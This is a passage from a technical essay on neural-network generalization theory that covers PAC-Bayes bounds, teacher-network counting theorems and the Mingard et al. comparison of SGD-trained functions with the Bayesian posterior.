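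If P(S) itself were 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, a poor limit would be right, because the prior would predict the labels hardly better than a coin. Fair coin flips would produce any particular list of 10,000 two-way labels with probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Using the exact (1 − ε)ⁿ instead of e^(−εn) changes a limit L to 1 − e^(−L), which lowers the limit from 69% to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

Results of this kind are called PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds. The general form allows any distribution Q over functions or weights, chosen after seeing the data. It replaces ln(1/P(S)) with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. If Q is the Bayesian posterior, Q/P equals 1/P(S) for every function that fits the data, so the two forms agree.

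To study SGD in this way, researchers usually choose a Q concentrated near the weights that SGD found. Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues (2019) reported in *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes* that this makes the divergence so large that the limit exceeds 100% in almost all applications. One reason is that the divergence grows with how precisely Q specifies each weight, including weights that hardly affect the function.

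### How tight the bounds are

In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) avoided that problem by working with functions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on five image datasets and 19 architectures, from simple fully connected networks to ResNet50, and compared the measured error with an upper limit on the error based on P(S). The limit stayed below 100% and was close enough to the measured error to be a reasonable quantitative guide. It rose and fell with the error as they changed the dataset, the architecture or the number of training examples, and it also gave an estimate of how fast the error falls with more data.

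They also proved that for large training sets the limit is within a constant factor of the best possible, if the error falls as a power of n. This is because P(S) is a product with one factor per example, and each factor is the probability that a draw from the posterior given the earlier examples labels the next one correctly. So ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the errors at each step, and the limit is roughly the average error over the learning curve. If the error after i examples is 1/√i, then after 10,000 examples the error is 1% and the average up to that point is 2%.

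That average includes the early mistakes, which is why a prior chosen with part of the data gives a tighter limit. In the same example, if we condition the prior on the first 5,000 examples and apply the theorem to the other 5,000, the average error over the second half is about 1.2%, so the limit falls from about 2% to about 1.2%, plus a small term for δ. The theorem still holds because the second half played no part in choosing the new prior. The learner is unchanged, since conditioning on one half and then the other gives the same posterior as conditioning on everything at once.

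Dziugaite and co-authors study the gain more generally in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020). For a common family of these bounds, the prior that gives the lowest bound on average is the mean of the posteriors the method would produce over all possible training sets. Nobody can compute this prior without knowing the distribution of the data, but part of the sample can be used to approximate it. According to *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, Pérez-Ortiz and co-workers did this in 2021 by training the centre of the prior on one part of the sample and evaluating the bound on the rest.

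So a loose bound is weak evidence against a fixed prior, because a different calculation may give a much tighter bound for the same learner. The success of data-dependent priors also doesn't show that training changed the prior in any sense that Bayes' rule doesn't already allow. A tight bound is more informative. It shows that the fixed prior would be enough for good generalization if the learner sampled from the posterior, but it doesn't show that SGD samples this way.

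P(S) depends only on the prior and the data, so it is the same for every optimizer. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that their bound does not capture the effects of the optimizer or of network width. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives a clearer example, in which the network also trains on an "attack set" of wrongly labelled extra examples. This steers it to a function that still fits S but generalizes badly, so the error rises while P(S) stays the same.

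### Why one small network implies many large ones

These bounds don't explain why P(S) should be large enough. The simplicity bound doesn't either, because it is only an upper bound on P(f). Since 2024, several papers have given lower bounds by showing that a function a small network can compute takes up a surprisingly large share of a big network's weight space.

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced all the labels and a wider "student" network of the same depth has to learn them. Every weight comes from a finite set of values that includes zero, and the prior makes all settings of the student's weights equally likely.

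For example, suppose the teacher has 20 inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases, and the student has 200 hidden neurons. Each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1. The student copies the teacher exactly if three of its hidden neurons have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other 197 have outgoing weights of zero. These conditions fix 63 + 197 = 260 weights. The other 3,940 weights can take any values because they lead into neurons that don't affect the output. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 4⁻²⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. This is much larger than the probability of about 10⁻²⁵²⁹ given by fixing all 4,200 weights.

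Write p for the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random fitting student has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

Their proof uses guess-and-check. The procedure can draw its list of random networks before the data arrive. A copy of the teacher will very probably appear within a small multiple of 1/p draws, and the search stops there at the latest, because the copy fits any data the teacher labelled. The learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that doesn't depend on the data, and the bound for a finite list grows with the logarithm of its length. The bound in terms of P(S) gives nearly the same result, because the teacher's function always fits the data and so P(S) is at least p.

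With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 3.8% for the student with 200 hidden neurons and about 29% for the one with 2,000. Counting all the weights would have given 58% and roughly 580%, respectively. Extra width therefore raises the limit, because each surplus neuron must still have an outgoing weight of zero, but by far less than the number of extra weights suggests.

In deeper networks, a surplus neuron needs a zero weight to every copied neuron in the next layer. If each neuron has its own multiplier, as some common normalization methods in effect provide, a single zero switches the neuron off. The required number of examples then falls to the order of the teacher's parameters plus the student's neurons, as Buzaglo put it in a talk. The theorem also implies that networks with high error are rare among those that fit the data. In the example with 200 hidden neurons, at most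 about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the fitting networks have an error of 10% or more, unless the training set is an unlucky one, which has an equally tiny probability.

These results depend on redundancy in the map from weights to functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate it with programs written as strings of C random bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. If a program including its marker takes 30 bits, the other C − 30 bits don't matter, and the program has probability of at least 2⁻³⁰ however large C is. If every valid program instead appeared exactly once in the list of possible settings, short programs would lose this advantage and the prior over programs would be uniform. A uniform distribution over weights therefore favours some functions over others, and which ones it favours depends on how the architecture uses the weights.

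The theorem also makes "simple" more concrete, because the favoured functions are those that a narrow network of the right depth can compute. This is a better guide than program length, which is misleadingly short for the copying function.

Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small a teacher would have to be for their limit to match the test error of standard networks on ImageNet. To match ResNet18's error of 30%, the teacher would need one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. To match ResNet50's error of 25%, it would need one twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 parameters. The researchers have no way of checking that such teachers exist, so these figures are not evidence that ImageNet has one. The theorem also assumes that the teacher makes no errors, which no known network achieves even on MNIST.

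### Wrong labels and continuous weights

Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a network that fits every label has to reproduce the mistakes. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) flips each of the teacher's labels with probability ε* and examines how a random network that fits the resulting data performs on new inputs. The networks have threshold neurons and connection weights of 0 or 1.

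The proof builds a fitting network from one part that copies the teacher and another that memorizes which training labels were flipped. Two further layers combine the parts by XOR, so the output differs from the teacher's exactly on the flipped examples. With n examples there are about 2^(nH(ε*)) ways to place the flips, where H(ε*) = −ε* log₂ ε* − (1 − ε*) log₂(1 − ε*). Any network that memorizes them so needs about nH(ε*) bits, or about 4,700 if 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong. Harel and colleagues show that a network of depth 14 needs only slightly more weights than this number of bits. Surplus neurons can again be inactive, which gives a useful lower bound on the prior probability of the whole construction.

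If the flips are independent of the inputs, the error on new noisy labels approaches 2ε*(1 − ε*). A network that departed from the teacher on a share ε* of new inputs, independently of the new flips, would have this error, because its answer disagrees with the noisy label when exactly one of them departs from the teacher. With ε* = 0.1, the error is 18% on noisy labels, where the best possible predictor has 10%, and 10% on correct labels. If the flips depend on the inputs in an arbitrary way, the theorem gives only an upper limit of 1 − 2^(−H(ε*)), or about 28% for the same ε*. The exact form of the bound based on P(S) gives the same limit if P(S) is about 2^(−nH(ε*)).

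Researchers call this tempered overfitting, meaning that the noise does damage, but much less than it could. The result requires a network with at least 16 layers, whose width must grow faster than n^(3/4), which is 1,000 neurons for 10,000 examples before logarithmic factors. The total number of neurons must also be small compared with n. Harel and colleagues concede that the requirements on depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

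Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, give a short PAC-Bayes proof of the teacher theorem and then drop the assumption of a perfect teacher. They replace the strict posterior with a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each setting by e^(−β × training error). A large β nearly requires a perfect fit. Most earlier bounds for Gibbs posteriors become vacuous once β exceeds the number of examples, according to *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025). A vacuous bound is correct for random labels but far too loose for easy data, so a useful bound in this range must depend on the data.

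The bound of Dziugaite and Roy does, through C(ε), the size of the smallest network with an error of at most ε. With high probability, a random draw has an error of at most

ε + constant × √(εC(ε)/n)

for whichever ε makes this smallest. A larger teacher reduces the first term and increases the second. If C(ε) grows no faster than ε^(−p), the error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(p+1)), which resembles the power laws that engineers observe when they train networks on more data. Dziugaite and Roy also obtain limits below 100% for MNIST.

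They then infer that if the observed error falls more slowly than n^(−1/(p+1)), the data must need larger networks than ε^(−p) allows. But the observed power laws come from gradient-trained networks, and the theorem concerns random draws from a Gibbs posterior. The inference works only if gradient training does at least about as well as the random draw, which is part of what is in dispute.

The counting argument fails for continuous weights because a random real number has probability zero of exactly equalling the teacher's weight. Buzaglo and colleagues cover continuous weights only for two-layer networks, and only if the data lie at least a certain distance from the points where the teacher's neurons switch. They find that for generic data this distance is close to the limits of numerical precision, so the result is no better than the one for weights restricted to a finite set of values.

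Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to deep ReLU networks with weights spread uniformly over an interval. They start from a small network of width w and depth d that approximates the target, and construct a whole region of weight space for a large network of width W and depth D. The construction treats the neurons of each layer in two groups:

- The first w neurons copy the small network. Each of their weights from other copying neurons may vary within a short interval around the original value, short enough that the output hardly changes.
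- The other neurons have strongly negative biases and receive only weak input from the first group, so the ReLU function sets their output to zero. The weights that lead out of them are therefore free.

About wW of the W² weights in each layer face a restriction, and the rest can take any value. This gives a lower limit on the volume of all fitting networks. The volume of bad ones has an upper limit, because a network with an error above t fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Dividing the second by the first limits the chance of drawing a bad network, and the resulting error is of the order

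wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors. The factor d arises because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so deeper small networks may need much shorter intervals. "Error" here means the share of inputs on which the output misses the target by more than a set tolerance. For a network with 1,000 neurons in each of ten layers, and a small network of width ten and depth three, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about ten million weights, so the saving is real, but the guarantee still needs well over 300,000 examples.

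Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt m of the labels. The proof adds to the small network a component that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted point. The spikes only show that enough fitting networks exist, and the theorem doesn't require the randomly drawn network to work this way. The error limit is then of order W(wD + m)d/n.

This part of the result is much weaker than it may sound, because if a constant share of the labels is corrupt, the bound contains that share multiplied by W. In a network of width 1,000, one corrupt label in a thousand makes the bound vacuous. Harel and colleagues' bound for independent label flips has no such term, but their proof requires binary weights and inputs. Nobody has yet proved an equally sharp result for continuous weights.

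### When random fitting networks fail

Fitting enough data from a simple source does not guarantee that nearly any large network will generalize, though the positive theorems might suggest it does. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove this for a setting where the effect of width is easy to follow.

The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. Low rank means that all the rows can be built by scaling and adding a few of them, so the entries constrain one another. The estimate is a product of d weight matrices, W_d ⋯ W₁, possibly with a nonlinear function applied between them. This is a neural network of depth d, which researchers often use as a test case. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit the measurements, and an estimate generalizes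 well if it also gets the unmeasured combinations of entries right.

Alexander and colleagues first increase the width and hold everything else fixed. If the activation function is antisymmetric, such as tanh or the identity, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, the remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. In the infinite-width limit, the entries of the product matrix become independent Gaussian variables, so conditioning on the measured entries is still a correct use of Bayes' rule but gives no information about the unmeasured ones.

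Gradient descent does much better. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and co-workers for two linear layers and suitably spread-out measurements. It shows that gradient descent with small steps and very small initial weights recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. They write that this is the first proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent.

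Adding depth reverses the result. If the target has rank one and there is no activation function between the layers, the chance that guess-and-check fits the data but generalizes badly falls in proportion to 1/depth. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so the product is close to rank one before any data are used. The prior therefore suits a rank-one target almost perfectly, but this match is a coincidence. For a target of rank two, the same concentration would presumably move the prior away from the right answer.

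In small experiments with five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with leaky ReLU.

The width theorem is consistent with the teacher theorems, which also allow wide networks, because the teacher theorems need, at a minimum, more examples than surplus neurons, and at a fixed n their limits also become vacuous as the width grows. The matrix task is also unusually unfavourable to wide networks. Each column of the matrix is the network's output on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and these inputs have nothing in common. With an antisymmetric function, a random wide network gives unrelated outputs on unrelated inputs. Images resemble one another, so priors in the infinite-width limit can still be informative about them.

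Two further conditions limit what these results imply about gradient descent. First, the width theorem holds for a fixed tolerance on the training loss, and Alexander and colleagues note that a small enough tolerance at each width might restore good generalization. Second, the theorem about gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights to shrink faster than the thirteenth power of the width grows, whereas the theorem about guess-and-check keeps that variance fixed. The claim P_SGD ≈ P_B requires comparing gradient descent with the posterior that belongs to its own starting distribution, which these theorems don't do. They do show that the usual random weights can give a useless posterior on a problem that gradient descent solves.

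| Source | Networks | Labels or target | Random fitting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Any depth, weights from a finite set | Perfect narrow teacher | Error falls as 1/n, rises with the number of neurons |
| Harel and colleagues | At least 16 layers, binary weights | Small teacher, flipped labels | Error near 2ε*(1 − ε*) for independent flips |
| Dziugaite and Roy | Weights from a finite set, Gibbs posterior | Imperfect teachers allowed | Teacher's error plus a penalty for its size |
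| Madhow and Wang | Deep ReLU, continuous weights | Small approximating network, some corrupt labels | Error of order wdWD/n, more with corrupt labels |
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Matrix product, antisymmetric function | Fixed number of measurements | No better than chance as width grows |
| Alexander and colleagues, depth | Matrix product, no function between layers | Rank one | Failure falls as 1/depth |

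The positive theorems concern the posterior, or a Gibbs version of it, rather than gradient descent, and Madhow and Wang call their own learning rule unrealistic. The guarantee could extend to gradient descent even if gradient descent sampled the posterior very poorly. Suppose training is at most R times as likely as the posterior to produce any given function. Then it is at most R times as likely to produce a bad one, and the error limit rises by only ln(R)/n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, R = 10²⁰ adds less than half a percentage point. However, none of these theorems limits R, which could grow exponentially with n.

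## Counting the functions that trained networks reach

If we train the same network many times from fresh random weights, we can count how often each function comes up and compare that frequency with the function's posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, published in its final version in 2021. The paper quantifies R, the factor by which training overproduces a function relative to the posterior, at least for functions that come up often.

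### How the count works

The main experiment uses MNIST, with the ten digits merged into two classes, even and odd. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and is fully connected, so every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The team drew random initial weights, trained the network on 10,000 images until it first classified them all correctly, and recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. They repeated this with the same images and new initial weights, usually between ten thousand and a million times per setting.

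A "function" here is a list of labels for the 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) such lists, and each is compatible with the training data.

Some readers asked why the team used test images, since they don't appear in the claim P_SGD ≈ P_B. Joar Skalse, one of the four authors, explained in an online discussion that the same function on all conceivable images would never come up twice, so the team used the test images to sort functions into groups. They used the correct test labels only to count each function's errors, not to sort the functions.

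Using more test images would separate functions more finely, but doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

### The posterior from a Gaussian process

Guess-and-check would take far too long with 10,000 images, so the team calculated the posterior in the infinite-width limit instead.

The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to normally distributed. The outputs for two images depend on the same weights, so they are correlated, and more strongly if the images are similar. For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights and no biases, two images whose pixel vectors are at an angle θ give outputs with correlation

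c = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

A second hidden layer applies the same formula to the angle whose cosine is c. We can thus calculate, without drawing any weights, that two images at an angle of 60° have a correlation of 0.609 after one hidden layer and 0.684 after two.

Suppose each output has prior variance 1, and we learn that the network outputs +1 on one of these images. By the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution, the output on the other image then has mean 0.684 and variance 1 − 0.684² = 0.532, so that output is positive with probability 83%.

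The same rule works for 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Let A be the table of covariances among the training images, C the table among the test images, and B the table between test and training images. If y lists the training labels as ±1, the test outputs have a joint normal distribution with

mean = B(A + s²I)⁻¹y

covariance = C − B(A + s²I)⁻¹Bᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and s² = 0.002 allows the training outputs to miss ±1 slightly. Each draw from this distribution gives 100 numbers, and their signs are a list of labels. The team drew a million such lists and counted them as they had counted the trained networks.

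This differs slightly from the posterior P_B defined at the start, which requires only that the training outputs have the right signs. In the example with two images, conditioning on the sign alone gives 74% instead of 83%. Mingard and colleagues chose the version used here because they trained these networks on the squared error (h − y)², which also pushes outputs towards ±1. They expected the difference to be small.

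For networks trained with the more common cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−hy)), they did condition on the signs. That posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a normal distribution using expectation propagation, which adjusts for one training example at a time.

### A few tens of functions out of 10³⁰

For the network trained with SGD on squared error, the two counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's two frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B. The mean test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior.

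The small disagreement is lopsided. About 23,000 of the million training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the million posterior draws, while only about 400 draws gave functions that training never reached. So SGD seems to reach improbable functions somewhat more often than posterior sampling does, and it generalizes slightly worse. We'd expect the opposite if SGD added a strong helpful bias of its own.

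R is therefore below about ten for the functions that carry most of the probability. By the argument about error limits, a factor of ten for every function would add only ln(10)/10,000, or 0.02 percentage points, to the limit on the error. But the count can't rule out a much larger R for rare functions. A million runs provide little information about any function with a probability below about 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of the 10³⁰ functions are far below that.

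To explore the rest of the posterior, the team flipped some of the correct test labels at random and estimated the probability of each resulting list by expectation propagation. More than half of all possible lists contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. The posterior can therefore favour accurate functions overall only if a function's probability falls extremely steeply as its number of errors rises. The estimated probabilities did fall steeply, roughly exponentially. The estimates are rough, since they summed to about 0.1 over all functions instead of 1. The team could only conjecture that P_SGD falls in the same way.

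### Why the two volumes might match

Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically that the volumes behind P_B and P_SGD should be related. If the regions of weights that compute different functions vary in size by dozens of orders of magnitude, the shape of the loss surface and the details of the optimizer would have to distort the regions of starting points that lead to each function enormously to cancel that variation.

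They compare this with an effect in evolution called "the arrival of the frequent". Many genetic sequences fold into the same RNA shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. An evolving population doesn't search at random, but it still tends to first reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often. The analogy seems apt because most of the training runs also stop at the first perfect fit.

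If this is the explanation, the agreement should weaken when the posterior is less uneven. It did weaken when the team randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions common to both samples still accounted for 99.3% of P_B, but only 24.3% of P_SGD, so about three quarters of the trained networks had reached functions that the posterior sample didn't contain. Their mean error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior.

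This supports the heuristic but also limits the claim, because many real datasets contain wrong labels. On such data, P_SGD ≈ P_B may be a poor approximation, even for a network and task where it works well with clean labels.

### Other networks and other data

The team repeated the comparison with two other kinds of network. Convolutional networks classified small pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, again merged into two classes. An LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, learned to tell positive from negative film reviews. The team also trained a fully connected network on a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. Every network in the table was trained on squared error, and "shared" functions are those that appeared in both samples. Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adapt the step size to each weight. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small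 patch of an image.

| Network and data | Error, trained | Error, posterior | Share of trained networks at shared functions | Share of posterior at shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, 20% of labels randomized | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, Fashion-MNIST, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
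| LSTM, film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

With randomized labels, training reached many functions that the posterior sample lacked, but on the ionosphere data, training covered a narrower set of functions than the posterior did. Some of the mismatch for the LSTM is probably due to small samples, since the team could complete only 2,200 training runs for it.

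The cross-entropy plots also show strong correlations, but these are weaker evidence. Expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities, so the team multiplied its estimates by a constant that made the probabilities of the functions found by training add up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. This scaling preserves the correlation, but we can no longer tell whether the original estimates matched the probabilities from training. It also assumes that training found nearly all the functions that matter to the posterior, but in the squared-error runs, the functions found by training accounted for about half of the posterior probability for the LSTM and the ionosphere data.

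Mingard and colleagues think the true agreement is better than these plots suggest. On Boolean functions of seven bits, where they could sample the posterior exactly, expectation propagation was inaccurate for the more complex functions, while the SGD frequencies stayed close to the exact posterior.

More training data improved the match. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability of the functions that Adagrad, another variant of SGD, reached. With little data, probability spreads over more functions, so two finite samples overlap less even if the underlying distributions are the same. The trend may still be real, because Pakman and colleagues found the same trend for accuracy.

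### How much the optimizer changes

P_B is the same for every optimizer, so switching optimizers isolates the effect of training. The team compared optimizers on the fully connected network, trained on MNIST with cross-entropy loss. With batches of 128 images, the mean error was 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop.

Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the step size) reduced the error with batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches helped instead. Training with Adam for 64 more passes through the data after the first perfect fit reduced the error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and brought the frequencies closer to the posterior.

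Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That is fair when the probabilities of functions span 30 orders of magnitude, since a factor of two or even ten is small on that scale, but less so for an engineer who cares whether the error is 1% or 2.6%. The team therefore separates why overparameterized networks generalize at all, which they think the prior explains, from how to make a working network generalize better, where the optimizer matters.

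One online critic objected that a correlation shows that the prior matters but doesn't rule out a further bias from SGD, and that the study gives no statistical measure of what the prior leaves unexplained. Skalse agreed that SGD contributes something but considered its contribution small compared with the prior's. He added that "roughly Bayesian" doesn't mean that exact Bayesian inference would generalize better, since SGD could follow the prior and still favor simple functions slightly more than the prior does. The critic later accepted the main conclusion, based on a rough estimate from the study's plots. The objection about the missing statistic still seems right to me, because without such a measure "approximately equal" has no agreed meaning.

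Some of the optimizer's influence may amount to tempering, or raising every posterior probability to the same power and rescaling. A power above 1 concentrates the distribution on its most probable functions, and a power below 1 flattens it. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) use a model of SGD's long-run behaviour to argue that it settles locally into a tempered posterior over weights. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports a small test in which they trained many identical fully connected networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but after tempering the two distributions almost coincided. They chose the tempering strength by how well the theory then fitted the SGD results, so the agreement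 is weaker evidence than it would be without an adjustable parameter.

### Would any two accurate methods agree?

Both methods label about 98% of the MNIST test images correctly, so some agreement is inevitable. Suppose two methods each mislabel any given image with probability 2%, independently of the other images. Each method then labels all 100 images correctly with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and produces any particular list with one error with probability 0.27%. The two methods assign the same probability to every function, although they have nothing in common except their accuracy.

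But in this example, it would take more than 160,000 functions to make up 90% of the probability, whereas in the experiment a few tens were enough. The errors must therefore be concentrated on a few hard images. The team confirmed this, finding that the probability of an error varied by many orders of magnitude from image to image. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for single images predicted the probabilities of whole functions well. The hardest images were also about as hard for the Gaussian process as for SGD.

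This makes the agreement less impressive than 913 matching functions may suggest. Ten images that can each be classified in two ways give 1,024 different lists, so the 913 matches may mostly reflect agreement on how hard a dozen or so images are. A badly written digit may be hard for any good classifier, whatever its prior.

A commenter named "interstice" made a similar objection under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online summary of the research. The commenter didn't find the agreement surprising, because the comparison used test images from the same distribution that both methods had learned to fit. Mingard replied that the agreement is unsurprising only if we already assume that SGD contributes little to the bias.

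The study contains a partial control for accuracy, though the team included it for another reason. If a network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the trained functions also follow a normal distribution, but its covariances differ and come from the neural tangent kernel (NTK). NTK samples had a mean error of 1.69%, between the posterior's 1.61% and SGD's 1.88%. However, the functions in ten million NTK samples covered only 65.8% of P_SGD, compared with 97.7% for the posterior, which suggests that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar functions.

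This is good evidence that the match with the posterior is not due to accuracy alone. It is also surprising, since the NTK, unlike the posterior, is a theory of gradient descent. The team suspected that the NTK's infinitely small steps explained the difference. But the NTK samples were also heavily concentrated on a single function with two errors, and a more concentrated distribution will miss rare functions even if it ranks the images in the same order of difficulty.

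For the convolutional network, trained networks and posterior draws gave the same list of labels more than 99% of the time, and the mean errors of about 2% imply that this list contains two mistakes. Two unrelated methods with 98% accuracy would be unlikely to make the same two mistakes unless those images are hard for any method, so the agreement is another hint that training and posterior sampling are related.

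Two more experiments would test the claim further. The first would compare the trained networks with the posteriors of several equally accurate priors, such as those of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a standard smooth Gaussian process. If the claim is right, each network should match its own posterior best. In the study, adding max-pooling to a convolutional network made the most common function with a single error more probable both in the posterior and among trained networks, which gives some support to this prediction.

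The other experiment would use images with no correct answer, such as pictures of clothes given to a network trained on digits. Any agreement on those images would have to come from a shared bias, because accuracy couldn't produce it.

Harder tasks would also help, because 98% accuracy on two classes leaves little room for disagreement. Mingard argued in the same discussion that the prior should be the default explanation for large networks until someone finds evidence against it. "Interstice" expected random sampling to be only a first approximation on complex problems. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose say the strongest form of the claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is likely false for real-world networks, but they find it a useful starting point for weaker versions.

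### What infinite width leaves out

The count compares networks of width 1,024 with the posterior for networks of infinite width. Earlier checks of the Gaussian process concerned the prior on a handful of images, and a small error there could grow once we condition on 10,000 labels. Pakman and colleagues object that the approximation does not directly apply to finite networks. Width can matter a great deal, as in the matrix task of Alexander and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues themselves note that in 2020 Wenzel and co-workers approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences from SGD.

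Skalse responded to such doubts by arguing that Gaussian processes also work well for large modern architectures such as ResNet50. He also thought it would be strange if networks and Gaussian processes generalized and resembled each other so closely for entirely different reasons. His argument is plausible, but similar error rates on large architectures don't show that the individual functions match.

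Commenters on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* pointed out that trained networks learn features, meaning that neurons in the early layers come to respond to useful patterns, such as the presence of a car. In the infinite-width posterior, by contrast, the early layers keep the random distribution they started with, and only the last layer reflects the data. "Interstice" concluded that SGD and random sampling probably work by different mechanisms and have different biases.

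Mingard replied that features help a narrow network to fit the data at all, but don't improve its bias. He argued that freezing random early layers and sampling only the last layer until the network fits gives the same posterior on average as sampling every layer, at any width. This is exactly true only if all random settings of the early layers make the data equally easy to fit. In a finite network, some settings make the data easier to fit than others, and sampling every layer favours those settings because it redraws all the layers after each failure. Random sampling of a finite network can therefore favour useful features to some extent, and the Gaussian process doesn't capture this effect. Mingard called his view a conjecture, and said he would accept it only once someone had rigorously compared finite networks trained by random sampling with the same networks trained by SGD.

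## Random search for fitting networks, compared with gradient descent

Several groups have compared random sampling with SGD on the same finite networks, though only on small problems, and their results conflict.

### Exact but slow

In guess-and-check, a random draw of weights gives a particular fitting function f with probability P(f), and one of the fitting functions with total probability P(S). The first network that passes the check therefore computes f with probability P(f)/P(S), which is the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S). This is exact at any width, not just in the infinite-width limit.

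Random search is slow because it takes 1/P(S) draws on average. Guessing two-class labels by coin flip would take an average of 2ⁿ attempts to get all n right, which is 65,536 for 16 images and 4.3 billion for 32. A prior that suits the data reduces the number of draws, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of images. Each extra image multiplies it by roughly 1/p, where p is the probability that a network that fits the earlier images also classifies the new one correctly. If p stayed at 83%, a hundred more images would multiply the number of draws by about 100 million. Most experiments have therefore used two classes and a few dozen images.

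### The volume hypothesis

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't follow the gradient. All thirteen generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimizer matters less than the shape of the loss surface.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimizer with guess-and-check, drawing each weight uniformly from [−1, 1]. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. LeNet is flexible enough to fit the training images perfectly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found by guess-and-check were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD,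 and much better than linear models.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, networks that generalize well occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data, so a random search for a fitting network will usually find one that generalizes well. Pakman and colleagues object that this is not a basic explanation, because whether a network generalizes well depends on the test data as well as the training set. They regard the large volume of good networks as a consequence of simplicity bias. That seems right, but the hypothesis still makes a testable prediction.

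Chiang and colleagues found the likeness between random and trained networks when they compared networks with similar normalized losses. They normalized the weights of each layer before calculating the loss because, once a network gets every label right, multiplying its weights by a large number makes the loss as small as we like without changing any label. In slides for a talk on the work, they say that SGD would do "much much better" if networks weren't sorted by loss, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses. This is a large concession for our purposes because the posterior covers all fitting networks, so a test of P_SGD ≈ P_B has to compare averages without sorting by loss.

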